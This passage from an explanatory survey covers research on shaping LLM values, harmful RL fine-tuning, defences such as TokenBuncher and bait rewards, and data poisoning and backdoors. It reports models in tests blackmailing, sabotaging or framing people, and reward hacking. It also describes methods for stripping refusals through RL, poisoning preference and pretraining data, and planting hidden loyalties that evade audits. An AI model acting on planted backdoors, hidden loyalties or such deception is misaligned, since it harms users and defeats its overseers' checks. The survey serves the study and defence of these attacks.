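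In conversation, both models trained on the documents did as well as or better than the third, which did not get this training, so even stories about malicious AIs seem to have done no harm. Korbak and colleagues suggest that any discussion of alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour during RL. But the benefit could also have come from training on more text of almost any sort. A comparison model trained on unrelated documents would have helped separate these explanations.

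In *(Mis)generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* (2026), Khursheed and colleagues also found little benefit from training on documents. Helpful-only training teaches a model to comply with every request, and it can cause wider misalignment. According to Jose and Stastny, Khursheed and colleagues tried to prevent this by training on example conversations based on a written set of principles. Adding documents brought no improvement over the conversations alone, and the models trained on the documents misbehaved more under certain prompts.

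The timing of the planting may explain some of the disagreement with Tice and colleagues. *Alignment Pretraining* cites work by Ji and colleagues in which models resisted further training and drifted back towards what they had learned in pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Some models were trained on the desired values from the first token of pretraining, others only later. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened the values in all of them, but the models trained on the values earliest still showed them most strongly.

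Starting early gave no clear protection in one test of harmful requests. The models complied with about 2% of the requests before the chemistry lessons and 20% to 60% afterwards, depending on the model. The lessons damaged the models' safeguards even though nobody was attacking them. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry samples brought the rate back to about 2% in every model.

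### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic has reported more success. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The model did so in 22% of tests. The obvious remedy, SFT on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, lowered the rate only to 15%.

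The researchers then had the assistant discuss its values in the example answers, as well as act on them. The misalignment rate fell to about 3% with those answers, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. They got the same result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million by using conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader set of automated tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misalignment rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles (its "constitution").

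Kutasov and colleagues sometimes put an instruction to be ruthless in front of well-behaved answers during training, and report that misalignment fell more when they did. This mirrors inoculation prompting. Under the earlier account, good behaviour is stronger evidence of good character when the instructions encourage the opposite.

Training a model on documents about the constitution, along with stories of AIs behaving admirably, also helped, cutting its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations unrelated to blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through RL.

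The two companies used different RL, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the OpenAI result. Korbak and colleagues rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding tasks, which did not particularly reinforce the planted values. Kutasov and colleagues chose RL tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the reward encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. The documents also differed. Anthropic's explained a set of principles in detail, while OpenAI's mostly showed AIs making choices. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the other fixed.

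Even the successful training left gaps. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, which suggests that they had partly learned facts about a character called Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than its successor, Opus 4.5. Training on situations close to those in a test can therefore make the test useless without fixing the problem it was meant to detect.

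Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on experience with many models, and it has some weight because published experiments tend to describe the methods that worked.

### RL that rewards good behaviour

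Good values can also come from the reward itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the data in an OpenAI model's RL with difficult conversations about subjects such as health, law and business. They rewarded fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model scored better on 44 of 53 separate tests than a model given the same amount of ordinary RL, and its average across all 53 was nine percentage points higher.

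The improvement also spread between subjects. A model trained to behave well only in health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and cheated less on impossible coding tasks. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to have a beneficial counterpart. A small drawback was that the model trained on all the subjects refused 2.7% of everyday requests instead of 1.5%.

In a control run, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they compared. Ethically difficult conversations were therefore not enough to produce the improvement without a reward for handling them well.

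They also tried to undo the result with SFT on bad medical advice. The model gave worse medical answers afterwards, but its score on a general misalignment test dropped by only 0.08 on a scale from zero to one, while the comparison model's dropped by 0.36. But the comparison model had not been through RL, so long RL of any kind might make a model harder to change.

### Whether harmful values would fade too

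If planting a tendency depends only on the training method, good and harmful tendencies should be equally durable under the same conditions. The table compares what happened to planted tendencies when later training supported them, worked against them or did neither.

| Planted tendency | Later training favoured it | Later training was neutral | Later training worked against it |
|---|---|---|---|
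| Good | Lasted through RL (Kutasov and colleagues) | Mostly faded (Korbak and colleagues) | Partly lasted through harmful SFT (Jagadeesh and colleagues) |
| Harmful | Grew until one model cheated on nearly every puzzle (Countdown-Code) | Mostly faded (Korbak and colleagues), but a backdoor survived (Boisvert and colleagues) | Fell below 20% under RL penalties (Countdown-Code) |

Only the middle column compares good and bad tendencies directly. The same researchers planted each kind in a separate copy of the same model, then trained both copies identically. The result supports the idea of symmetry for one model and one collection of documents. The studies in the other two columns differ in nearly everything, including how the tendency got into the model.

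The backdoor in the middle column is an exception. Its cue did not appear during RL, so training had no opportunity to change it. A good value that survived this way would not be useful, because a developer wants it to guide the model everywhere. But someone planting harm may be satisfied with a behaviour that appears in only one situation.

A planted good value has failed if it fades until it appears in only 1% of answers, but a harmful habit that fades to the same level may still hurt somebody every day in a widely used product.

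Other differences favour the good values. A developer can keep adding safety examples at every stage, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* did with its 3,000 examples, while an outsider who plants something once usually can't add more later. Commercial models also go through safety training, which Korbak and colleagues deliberately left out. Their bad documents did little lasting damage even without it, but they did not test whether safety training would remove the remaining damage.

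The reward probably matters more than any of this. Suppose the phone company's assistant gives candid advice in half of its replies and pushes the expensive plan in the other half. If pushing the plan scores 0.4 points higher and β is 0.2, the odds formula multiplies the odds of pushing by exp(2), or about 7.4, and candid advice falls to 12% of replies. If candid advice scores 0.4 points higher instead, the same starting model ends up giving it in 88% of replies.

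None of these studies planted good values and matching harmful ones in the same model and then ran RL that rewarded each in turn. None tested whether training on constitution documents still works when RL rewards cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in tasks that encourage it. The phone company's articles about honest salespeople would have the same limitation, because the company would still award a point for every upgrade.

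## RL that rewards harmful answers, and a defence against it

Any harm from the phone company's reward for upgrades is accidental, but a swindler could deliberately run the same kind of RL with a score that favours harmful answers. Developers train their assistants to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons or cyberattacks. The swindler would want a model that no longer refuses these requests but is still competent enough to be useful.

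Most research on this threat has assumed the attacker would use SFT. Feng and colleagues compared SFT with RL, found RL more dangerous, and built TokenBuncher to defend against it.

### Harmful SFT and harmful RL compared

An attacker using harmful SFT has to write or find examples of harmful answers. With harmful RL, the attacker needs only requests and a way to score the answers, because the model writes them itself.

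Feng and colleagues gave each method about the same computing time on three models with three to eight billion parameters. They ran SFT at three strengths, set by how far each training step moves the weights. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. Harmful answers are replies that a separate classifier judged unsafe, out of all replies to a standard set of dangerous requests. Harmful expertise is the score on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which the researchers rewrote to add a malicious purpose to each.

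| Training | Harmful answers | School arithmetic | Harmful expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 89.4 | 15.0 |
| Gentle SFT | 30.0 | 87.6 | 30.4 |
| Medium SFT | 65.5 | 33.2 | 52.1 |
| Strong SFT | 68.1 | 49.4 | 11.8 |
| RL | 78.6 | 89.2 | 65.3 |

With SFT, the attacker had to choose between a capable model that still refused most requests and a compliant one that had lost much of its arithmetic ability. RL produced the most harmful answers and barely affected that ability.

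Feng and colleagues report that RL reduced general ability by 25.2% less than SFT did and led to a 50.1% better score on harmful expertise. Both figures match a comparison with medium SFT, averaged over the three models. Medium SFT lowered the models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge by about 25.5%, and RL lowered them by 0.4%. Gentle SFT lowered them by only about 4%, so RL's advantage in general ability depends heavily on which SFT run it is compared with. But the gently trained models gave fewer harmful answers than the RL models and scored lower on harmful expertise in every case.

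RL probably does less damage because the model learns from its own answers, which are already close to what it would normally write. SFT trains it to imitate somebody else's answers, including their style and mistakes. All the SFT runs used answers from one public dataset, so part of SFT's damage may be due to the quality of those answers.

Each expertise question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The untouched model scored 15%, presumably because it refused to answer many of the questions. A higher score therefore reflects willingness to answer as well as knowledge, and RL may only have let the model use biology it had learned in pretraining.

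Other researchers have found the same weakness. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which harmful RL damaged safety more than harmful SFT did. They also tested the attack on Thinking Machines' service Tinker and put its cost as low as $20. On one standard test, the harmfulness score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.25 to 79.2. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that RL on very little data can weaken a model's refusals across many kinds of request.

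*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss, in which the company used RL to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level the company classes as high risk. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The finding applies to one model in August 2025, and a developer would have to repeat the test for each stronger model.

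### Why defences against SFT do poorly

Researchers have proposed many ways to prepare a model's weights so that harmful fine-tuning fails. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen of these defences into two groups. Defences in the first group are designed to stop the model from learning harmful answers. For example, RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise, and Booster simulates a harmful training step and reduces how much the model would learn from it. Defences in the second group, such as CTRAP and SEAM, let the attack proceed but are designed to make it ruin the model.

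These methods assume that the attacker uses SFT, where the target answers stay fixed. A defender can collect similar answers, work out how training on them would change the weights, and prepare the model to resist that change. RL has no fixed targets, and each round reinforces whichever of the model's own rollouts scored best, so the direction of the weight updates changes as the model changes. A defence may block one way of producing harmful answers but leave others, and RL will strengthen any that appear in the rollouts. When Feng and colleagues attacked models protected by four of these defences, the protection was gone within 50 training steps.

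Many of the defences are weak even against SFT. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of them on four models by training for longer than the defences' designers usually had. The model became more harmful in all 72 runs, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model. Some runs also damaged the model's abilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of them with added defences. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from zero to one while lowering a general knowledge score by no more than a tenth.

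Neither study included RL among its attacks. A defence that does well in either one could therefore still fail against RL.

### Taking away the variation that RL needs

TokenBuncher relies on the fact that RL needs differences between rollouts. As the advantage calculation showed, the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all earn the same score. If a model answered every harmful request with the same refusal, the swindler's scoring rule would give every rollout in a group the same score.

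The usual measure of variation is entropy. For the next token, it is

entropy = −sum of (*p* × log *p*)

where *p* is the probability of each possible token. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.06, and if one token is certain, it is zero. In an ordinary RL run on school arithmetic, Feng and colleagues saw a model's entropy fall as its accuracy rose. They reasoned that a defender could use up the entropy on harmful requests in advance, while the model still refuses them.

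They support this with a proof that the size of an RL update is at most a constant multiplied by the square root of the entropy. The main step uses a simpler quantity, the chance that two independently drawn answers differ:

chance of a difference = 1 − sum of *p*²

The update is at most the constant multiplied by the square root of the chance that two of the model's answers differ, and this chance is never greater than the entropy. If a model gives one particular refusal 99.9% of the time, two of its answers will differ about 0.2% of the time, so the update is at most 4.5% of the constant. The proof assumes that the model is still close to its starting point, so it applies better to the beginning of an attack than to a long one, where small updates can also add up.

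The simplest version of the idea adjusted the weights directly to lower the entropy of the model's answers to a set of harmful requests. This helped only moderately. After harmful RL, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 42% of the dangerous requests, compared with 79% without the defence. The model's answers to the defender's requests varied little, but the attacker used different requests, and the answers to those varied more. RL reinforced the harmful answers that still appeared.

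Feng and colleagues therefore used RL for the defence too. The model writes several answers to each harmful request, and answers with lower entropy score higher. The effect carries over better to new requests because the model learns from a wide range of its own answers, including unusual ones. On ordinary requests, the score instead penalises any departure from the original model, so that normal answers stay as varied as before.

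### Making the model collapse if pushed further

A second problem is that the less likely tokens keep their old order even when entropy is low. Suppose the model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99.9% of the time. The other tokens share the remaining 0.1%, but "Sure" may still be far more likely than "teapot". If an attacker makes "Sorry" unlikely enough, the model starts with "Sure" instead and gives a fluent harmful answer.

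The second part of TokenBuncher, the Token Noiser, scrambles this order. It trains the model to keep about 99% of the probability on the safe token and spread the rest at random over all the others, so "Teapot" may be as likely as "Sure". This noise is too small to affect normal use, but an attack that moves probability away from the refusal also strengthens the noise, which turns the answers into gibberish. Training begins with a short period of entropy training alone, then alternates between the two kinds.

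To see whether the noise was necessary, the researchers attacked Qwen2.5-7B with and without it. The model gave almost no harmful answers either way, but after the attack it got 47% of the harmful expertise questions right without the noise and 8% with it. So a model can refuse nearly every dangerous request on a standard test and still answer multiple-choice questions on the same subjects. When the attacker rewarded variation as well as harm, the model gave harmful answers to 72% of the dangerous requests without the noise and 1.6% with it.

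### Results and the cost to ordinary users

Feng and colleagues report that TokenBuncher lowered the share of harmful answers by an average of 52.4 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for RepNoise and 10.1 for CTRAP. The averages for TokenBuncher and RepNoise include models that nobody had attacked, so they understate TokenBuncher's effect on attacked models and overstate RepNoise's. The first column of the table below covers only attacked models, averaged over two sets of harmful requests and four RL methods. The other columns describe the protected models before any attack. General ability is the average score on two mathematics tests and one general knowledge test. The last column uses harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. All figures are percentages, averaged over the three models.

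| Defence | Harmful answers after RL | General ability | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 64.0 | 95.3 |
| RepNoise | 61.7 | 52.3 | 46.4 |
| SEAM | 56.6 | 40.2 | 44.4 |
| CTRAP | 55.4 | 42.2 | 80.4 |
| Booster | 52.8 | 45.4 | 72.7 |
| TokenBuncher | 0.6 | 63.8 | 92.7 |

TokenBuncher made the model only slightly worse for ordinary users. The older defences did badly in every column, and models using them sometimes refused more than half of the harmless requests. The researchers ran these defences with their default settings. More careful tuning might have reduced the damage, but tuning alone seems unlikely to close a gap of more than 50 points in the first column.

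The protected models also scored about as well as the originals on a test of creative thinking, which depends on varied answers. They could still learn harmless skills through SFT or RL, and the protection remained afterwards. A company that builds on somebody else's model could therefore adapt a protected model to its own customers without undoing the defence.

Feng and colleagues then tried to break their own defence. Harmful answers stayed at or below 2% when they trained five times as long, compared more rollouts, or hid the harmful data among harmless examples. They also tried and failed to plant a backdoor through RL. The defence was clearly weaker against requests phrased very differently from those the defender had trained on, which raised the rate of harmful answers to about 14%. Adding some of these requests to the defender's data brought the rate back to nearly zero, but this requires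 the defender to anticipate them.

Feng and colleagues call TokenBuncher a first attempt, and the largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters. Defences in this field have often looked strong until other people attacked them, and *TamperBench* and *A Few Steps Further* did not include TokenBuncher.

### When harmful SFT comes first

TokenBuncher works by leaving RL almost no harmful behaviour to reinforce. Harmful SFT could restore that behaviour, much as the teacher's cheats in Countdown-Code gave RL cheating to strengthen.

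Feng and colleagues tested this by giving protected models increasing amounts of harmful SFT, followed by harmful RL. The models became more harmful but also got worse at mathematics. They then combined TokenBuncher with part of SEAM, which makes harmful SFT damage the model's general abilities. Even a small amount of harmful SFT then caused a substantial loss of ability. The attacker could make the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one only if it lost much of its ability.

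How much protection this offers depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs help with difficult chemistry or a complicated cyberattack would have little use for a model that can no longer reason, but a swindler who wants threatening letters might not care whether it can do mathematics. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can still get harmful-sounding answers from a damaged model. The combination also depends on an SFT defence. Zloczower and colleagues found that such defences wear off with longer training, although SEAM was not one of the six they tested.

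### Testing the customer's score

A company that sells RL as a service runs the training itself, so it doesn't have to rely on protection built into the weights. Huang and colleagues use the company's control over training to test what the customer is rewarding.

During training, the service secretly mixes a few openly harmful answers from a separate model, the bait, with the trained model's own answers. The customer's scoring rule then scores them all, and the service calculates

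difference = average score of the bait − average score of the model's own answers

If the difference is zero or more, the rule seems to favour harm. The service then reverses the sign of every score in that group, so training discourages what the customer tried to reward. The service never trains the model on the bait.

The researchers simulated customers who mixed harmful requests with a legitimate task. In the main test, a number game, the harmfulness score after training was 28.6 without the defence and 6.8 with it, about the same as before training. The defence did not reduce performance on the legitimate task. It was less effective on two other tasks, where it lowered the harmfulness score from 59.4 to 14.5 and from 61.1 to 22.0.

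At first, the method wrongly flagged up to 75% of the groups from the legitimate task. This did little damage because the untrained model usually failed every attempt in those groups, and reversing rewards that are all zero changes nothing. A customer who knows about the bait could try to disguise the preference for harm. Huang and colleagues tried one such disguise, which escaped detection in at most about 30% of the harmful groups and spoiled the attacker's own training signal.

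The service has to keep a harmful model to write the bait, and would need to guard that model carefully. But the idea could also help catch honest mistakes. The phone company could add a few blatantly pushy replies to its rollouts and check whether they score higher than the assistant's own. If they did, the company would know that its reward favoured pushiness before the assistant had learned to be pushy.

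### Rewarding the majority answer

RL can also change how often a model refuses even when the reward doesn't measure harm. In test-time RL, a model keeps training on the questions people give it, without access to the correct answers. It answers each question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and earns a reward for each attempt that gives that answer. The method can improve mathematical reasoning because a model's most common answer is often right.

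The vote also exaggerates small majorities. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time, a majority vote among 25 of its answers will favour refusal about 85% of the time. Training then makes refusal more common, which makes the next vote more lopsided. If a model usually complies, the same process could make it comply more often.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on five small Qwen and Llama models. They mixed competition mathematics problems with harmful requests from three collections, which gave fifteen combinations of model and collection. In twelve, the model initially complied with fewer than half of the harmful requests. Test-time RL lowered the compliance rate in eleven of those twelve and left it at 1% in the other. Training on the mathematics problems alone usually had little effect on refusals.

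The evidence that RL strengthens harmful answers is weaker. In three combinations, the model already complied with most harmful requests before RL. The rate of harmful answers then rose from 82% to 94% in one, fell from 90% to 88% in another, and fell from 74% to zero in the third.

Khattar and colleagues attribute the difference to how the method counts votes. It compares only the end of each answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 74 out of 100 answers are harmful but no two of those end alike, 26 refusals with the same ending win the vote. This could explain the drop from 74% to zero.

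When the researchers replaced the harmful requests with ordinary instructions, all five models became more willing to answer harmful requests. The largest increase was from 4% to 20%. Rewarding the models for following instructions had apparently made them more compliant in general. Adding either kind of request also made the models improve less at mathematics.

TokenBuncher probably benefits from the same tendency, since training a model to vary less usually favours the answer it already gives most often. That helps when the model nearly always refuses, but a reasoning model from DeepSeek gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests on one test and 37% on another before any attack. This may be why the defence did less well on that model. With TokenBuncher, the rate was about 12% on both tests, and harmful RL barely changed it. The defence kept the attacker from making the model worse, but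 it may also have fixed some of the model's existing harmful answers in place. Feng and colleagues recommend that developers finish ordinary safety training before applying TokenBuncher.

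## Data poisoned by outsiders

Poisoning means altering some of a model's training data to change its behaviour. The developer still runs the training and usually doesn't know about the change. Unlike a swindler who runs the RL, most people who might want to influence a popular model can't choose what the training rewards, but they can write web pages, upload example answers or rate a chatbot's replies, and developers train on all of these.

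Suppose a handset maker adds a few dozen conversations to a public collection of customer service transcripts. In each one, the assistant helps the customer and praises the maker's handset where it fits naturally. The phone company downloads the collection, mixes it with its own 3,000 conversations and trains its model in good faith.

### Preference data with a slant

In 2024, developers commonly trained assistants on preference data. Each record contains a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. A separate reward model learns from these records to score answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. Collecting the labels is expensive, so many developers used public datasets.

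In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested what an outsider could achieve by adding records to two such collections. They picked six subjects, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and tried to make a model mention each one either favorably or unfavorably. Across the two collections, this made 24 attacks. In their scenario, the developer used the same records for SFT and for training the reward model, so the poisoned records were used in both.

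| | Assistant conversations | Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original preference records | 44,000 | 349,000 |
| Poisoned records added | 2,000 (4.6%) | 3,500 (1%) |
| Poisoned share of SFT examples | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| Clean reward model prefers the slanted answer | 22% | 65% |
| Poisoned reward model prefers the slanted answer | 88% | 90% |

The last two rows compare a slanted answer with the one people originally preferred. On ordinary records, the poisoned reward models matched people's preferences about 72% of the time, as often as the clean ones, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the poisoning.

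For RL, the researchers used a method called Best-of-N, in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the model learns to imitate the picks. They ran three rounds. They counted an attack as successful if slanted answers became more common over the rounds and made up at least 10% of answers by the end. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In most experiments, one round could double the number of slanted answers.

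Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attacks that aimed for praise, the model's top-scoring answer ended up praising the subject on at least 95% of the test prompts. In five of the twelve that aimed for criticism, the top-scoring answer ended up criticizing the subject on 3% or less of the prompts.

Some arithmetic explains how the effect can grow so quickly. If a share *p* of the model's answers is slanted, then

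chance that at least one of 32 answers is slanted = 1 − (1 − *p*)³²

If the assistant gives slanted answers at a rate of *p* = 1%, about 28% of groups of 32 answers will contain at least one. A reward model that always scored slanted answers highest would pick one for 28% of the prompts. After the assistant was trained on those picks, nearly every group of 32 would contain a slanted answer. If the reward model's scores didn't depend on slant, it would pick slanted answers 1% of the time, and their share would stay the same. Real reward models are less consistent, but the slant grows fast only if the assistant sometimes produces it and the reward model scores it higher.

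A clean reward model may protect against this poisoning. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had one choose among a poisoned assistant's answers, it picked few slanted answers until most of the answers were slanted. They recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least a different one from the SFT data. They didn't train the assistant further on the clean reward model's picks, so it is unclear how well the protection would last over several rounds.

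In the most successful attacks, the model mentioned the subject even where it was irrelevant, so users would soon have noticed. More recent experiments have planted narrower preferences. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a hidden loyalty to one party. Even when only 3.125% of the training examples were poisoned, the loyalty appeared almost exclusively in the intended situations and never extended to other parties. Five methods of questioning these models detected the loyalty at most 3.3% of the time.

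The researchers had more success when they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how worrying each training example was. At the lowest poison share, it gave three examples the highest rating, one of which was poisoned. That is enough to make a developer look more closely, but not nearly enough to clean the dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues had considered detection ineffective against their attack because the slanted answers closely resembled the originals. Slanted answers such as a friendly remark about a soft drink may still be harder to spot than a secret loyalty.

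Outsiders may not need a dataset. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that they could gradually shift a model's behaviour by gaming the feedback developers collect from users. Guo, Shi and colleagues found in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) that poisoned prompts can also plant a backdoor during RL.

### Coding agents with a poisoned pretraining corpus

Developers can keep their fine-tuning data private, but they take most of their pretraining data from the public web. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can only put documents online could plant a backdoor that survives everything the developer does afterwards.

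Researchers pretrained three Qwen3 models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data and linked a cue to a harmful action on the user's computer. The researchers then used clean data to train each model as a command-line agent. This training started with SFT, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference records without a reward model, and finally GRPO on command-line tasks.

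The researchers tested one cue that can occur naturally in a user's request and another so rare that an attacker would have to put it where the agent will read it. For each cue, the table gives the percentage of test prompts containing it on which the finished agent took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | Naturally occurring cue | Rare cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
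| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Clean post-training made little difference. For the largest model and the natural cue, the figure was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end. For the rare cue, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same points. The cues presumably never appeared in the GRPO tasks, so RL could not penalise the behaviour.

Clean SFT even made the backdoor succeed more often. Success rates were low right after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversational format in which the agent works. A developer who tested the pretrained model in that format would have underestimated the problem.

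Ordinary tests of the finished agent would not have revealed the poisoning either. On a standard set of command-line requests, the poisoned agents never took the harmful action and were about as capable as clean ones. Clean agents never took the harmful action even when the cue was present, so the poisoning was responsible for it.

Counting over 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it may be. Hu and colleagues justify this by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the cue many times and the attacker needs only one success. If every prompt had the same chance *s* of success on each attempt, then

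share of prompts with at least one success = 1 − (1 − *s*)³²

A result of 92.7% would then require an *s* of only about 8%. At the other extreme, the agent might take the action on every attempt for 92.7% of the prompts and never for the rest, which would make the average per attempt 92.7%. For the rare cue, the corresponding limits are about 0.35% and 10.5%. At the lower limit, someone who knew the rare cue and tried it once on each of a hundred prompts would probably not see the action.

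Results also varied by chance between training runs. One run with the rare cue ended at 20.0%, but the average of three runs was 10.5%, so the other two averaged about 6%. The increase with model size was more consistent, appearing in every configuration. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody has tested this by pretraining a poisoned model of that size.

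### Why clean training leaves a backdoor in place

Several other studies found that further clean training did little to remove the planted behavior. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites Anthropic's earlier finding that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers poisoned the reasoning examples used to train a 14-billion-parameter model. Another round of SFT on clean examples lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%.

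One possible explanation comes from the odds calculation used for the trading dispatchers. A clean example without the cue is equally likely whether or not the model should have the backdoor, so even a million of them don't change the odds. Only examples in which the cue is present and the assistant behaves normally count against the backdoor, and a defender who doesn't know the cue can't write them.

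In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned samples into the training data. Clean training can therefore weaken a backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the cue that triggers it can't tell when it is gone.

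In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct remedy. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known cue, then trains the model to behave normally when that cue appears, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. Some of the others survived unchanged, and in some cases the old cue now set off the new action. Training away the known backdoor then removed most of the survivors. The original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs the researchers measured after this step.

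Training away the known backdoor by teaching the model to carry on with the user's task brought the original backdoor's rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Teaching the model to point out the cue and refuse the harmful action did so in 14 of 18. Carrying on with the task may have worked better because it is closer to what the defender wants for every cue, including unknown ones.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When a model had two to four, planting a defensive backdoor removed only about 36% of them. Training the defensive backdoor away then removed most of the rest.

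The defence is promising because the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's cue. But without the cue, the defender can't test whether the old backdoor is gone. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original cue in one cleaned model's internal activity, although the model behaved normally. They planted all their backdoors through fine-tuning, so the method might work less well against a backdoor acquired during pretraining.

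### A fixed number or a share of the data

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to test whether a huge dataset would dilute a small amount of poison. The larger models were trained on more text, as is usual in practice. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents that trained a model to write gibberish when given a cue.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest models' training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest models'. The largest models were therefore trained on more than twenty times as much clean text, but the extra text did not protect them.

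Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a cue was present, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, as the odds calculation would predict.

Other results seem to show that the share of poisoned examples matters. In *Thought-Transfer*, the attack's success rate rose with this share and passed 80% when 2% of the examples were poisoned. Hu and colleagues tested lower shares on their largest model with the rare cue, using one run for each. The attack succeeded at least once on 20.0% of prompts when 0.1% of the examples were poisoned, on 0.8% of prompts at 0.01%, and on 1.4% at 0.0005%. They attribute the slight rise at the lowest share to chance.

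But lowering the share of bad examples in a dataset of fixed size also lowers their number, so the experiment by Hu and colleagues can't separate the effects of share and number. Countdown-Code, where it was enough for about one percent of the examples to show cheating, has the same limitation. The test by Souly and colleagues is more informative because they changed the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed.

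Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents isn't a universal threshold. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens and reliably made the models write gibberish. The lowest poisoning rate in the coding-agent experiment amounted to 2,500 shorter documents with about 500,000 tokens, and the agent took the harmful action on only 1.4% of the prompts. The agent had to learn a more complicated behaviour, and that behaviour had to survive three stages of clean training, which Souly and colleagues did not test. A fixed number of documents may be enough for each behaviour, but that number probably differs greatly between behaviours.

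The share clearly matters when the harm is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. If ε is the share of corrupted tokens, their results fit

relative increase in perplexity ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that *a* would normally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with ε, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers. They suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of what a model learns, and training that pays more attention to rare examples also gives poison more influence.

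These findings are compatible. Corrupted text and clean text influence the same predictions, so adding clean text helps counter the corruption. It does little to counter a backdoor because clean data hardly ever contains the cue.

The slanted answers in *Best-of-Venom* probably fall in between. They had no hidden cue, so every clean answer that didn't mention Coca-Cola was some evidence against mentioning it. The phone company's own 3,000 conversations would work against the handset maker's in the same way, but they would offer much less protection if the praise appeared only when customers asked about one obscure feature.

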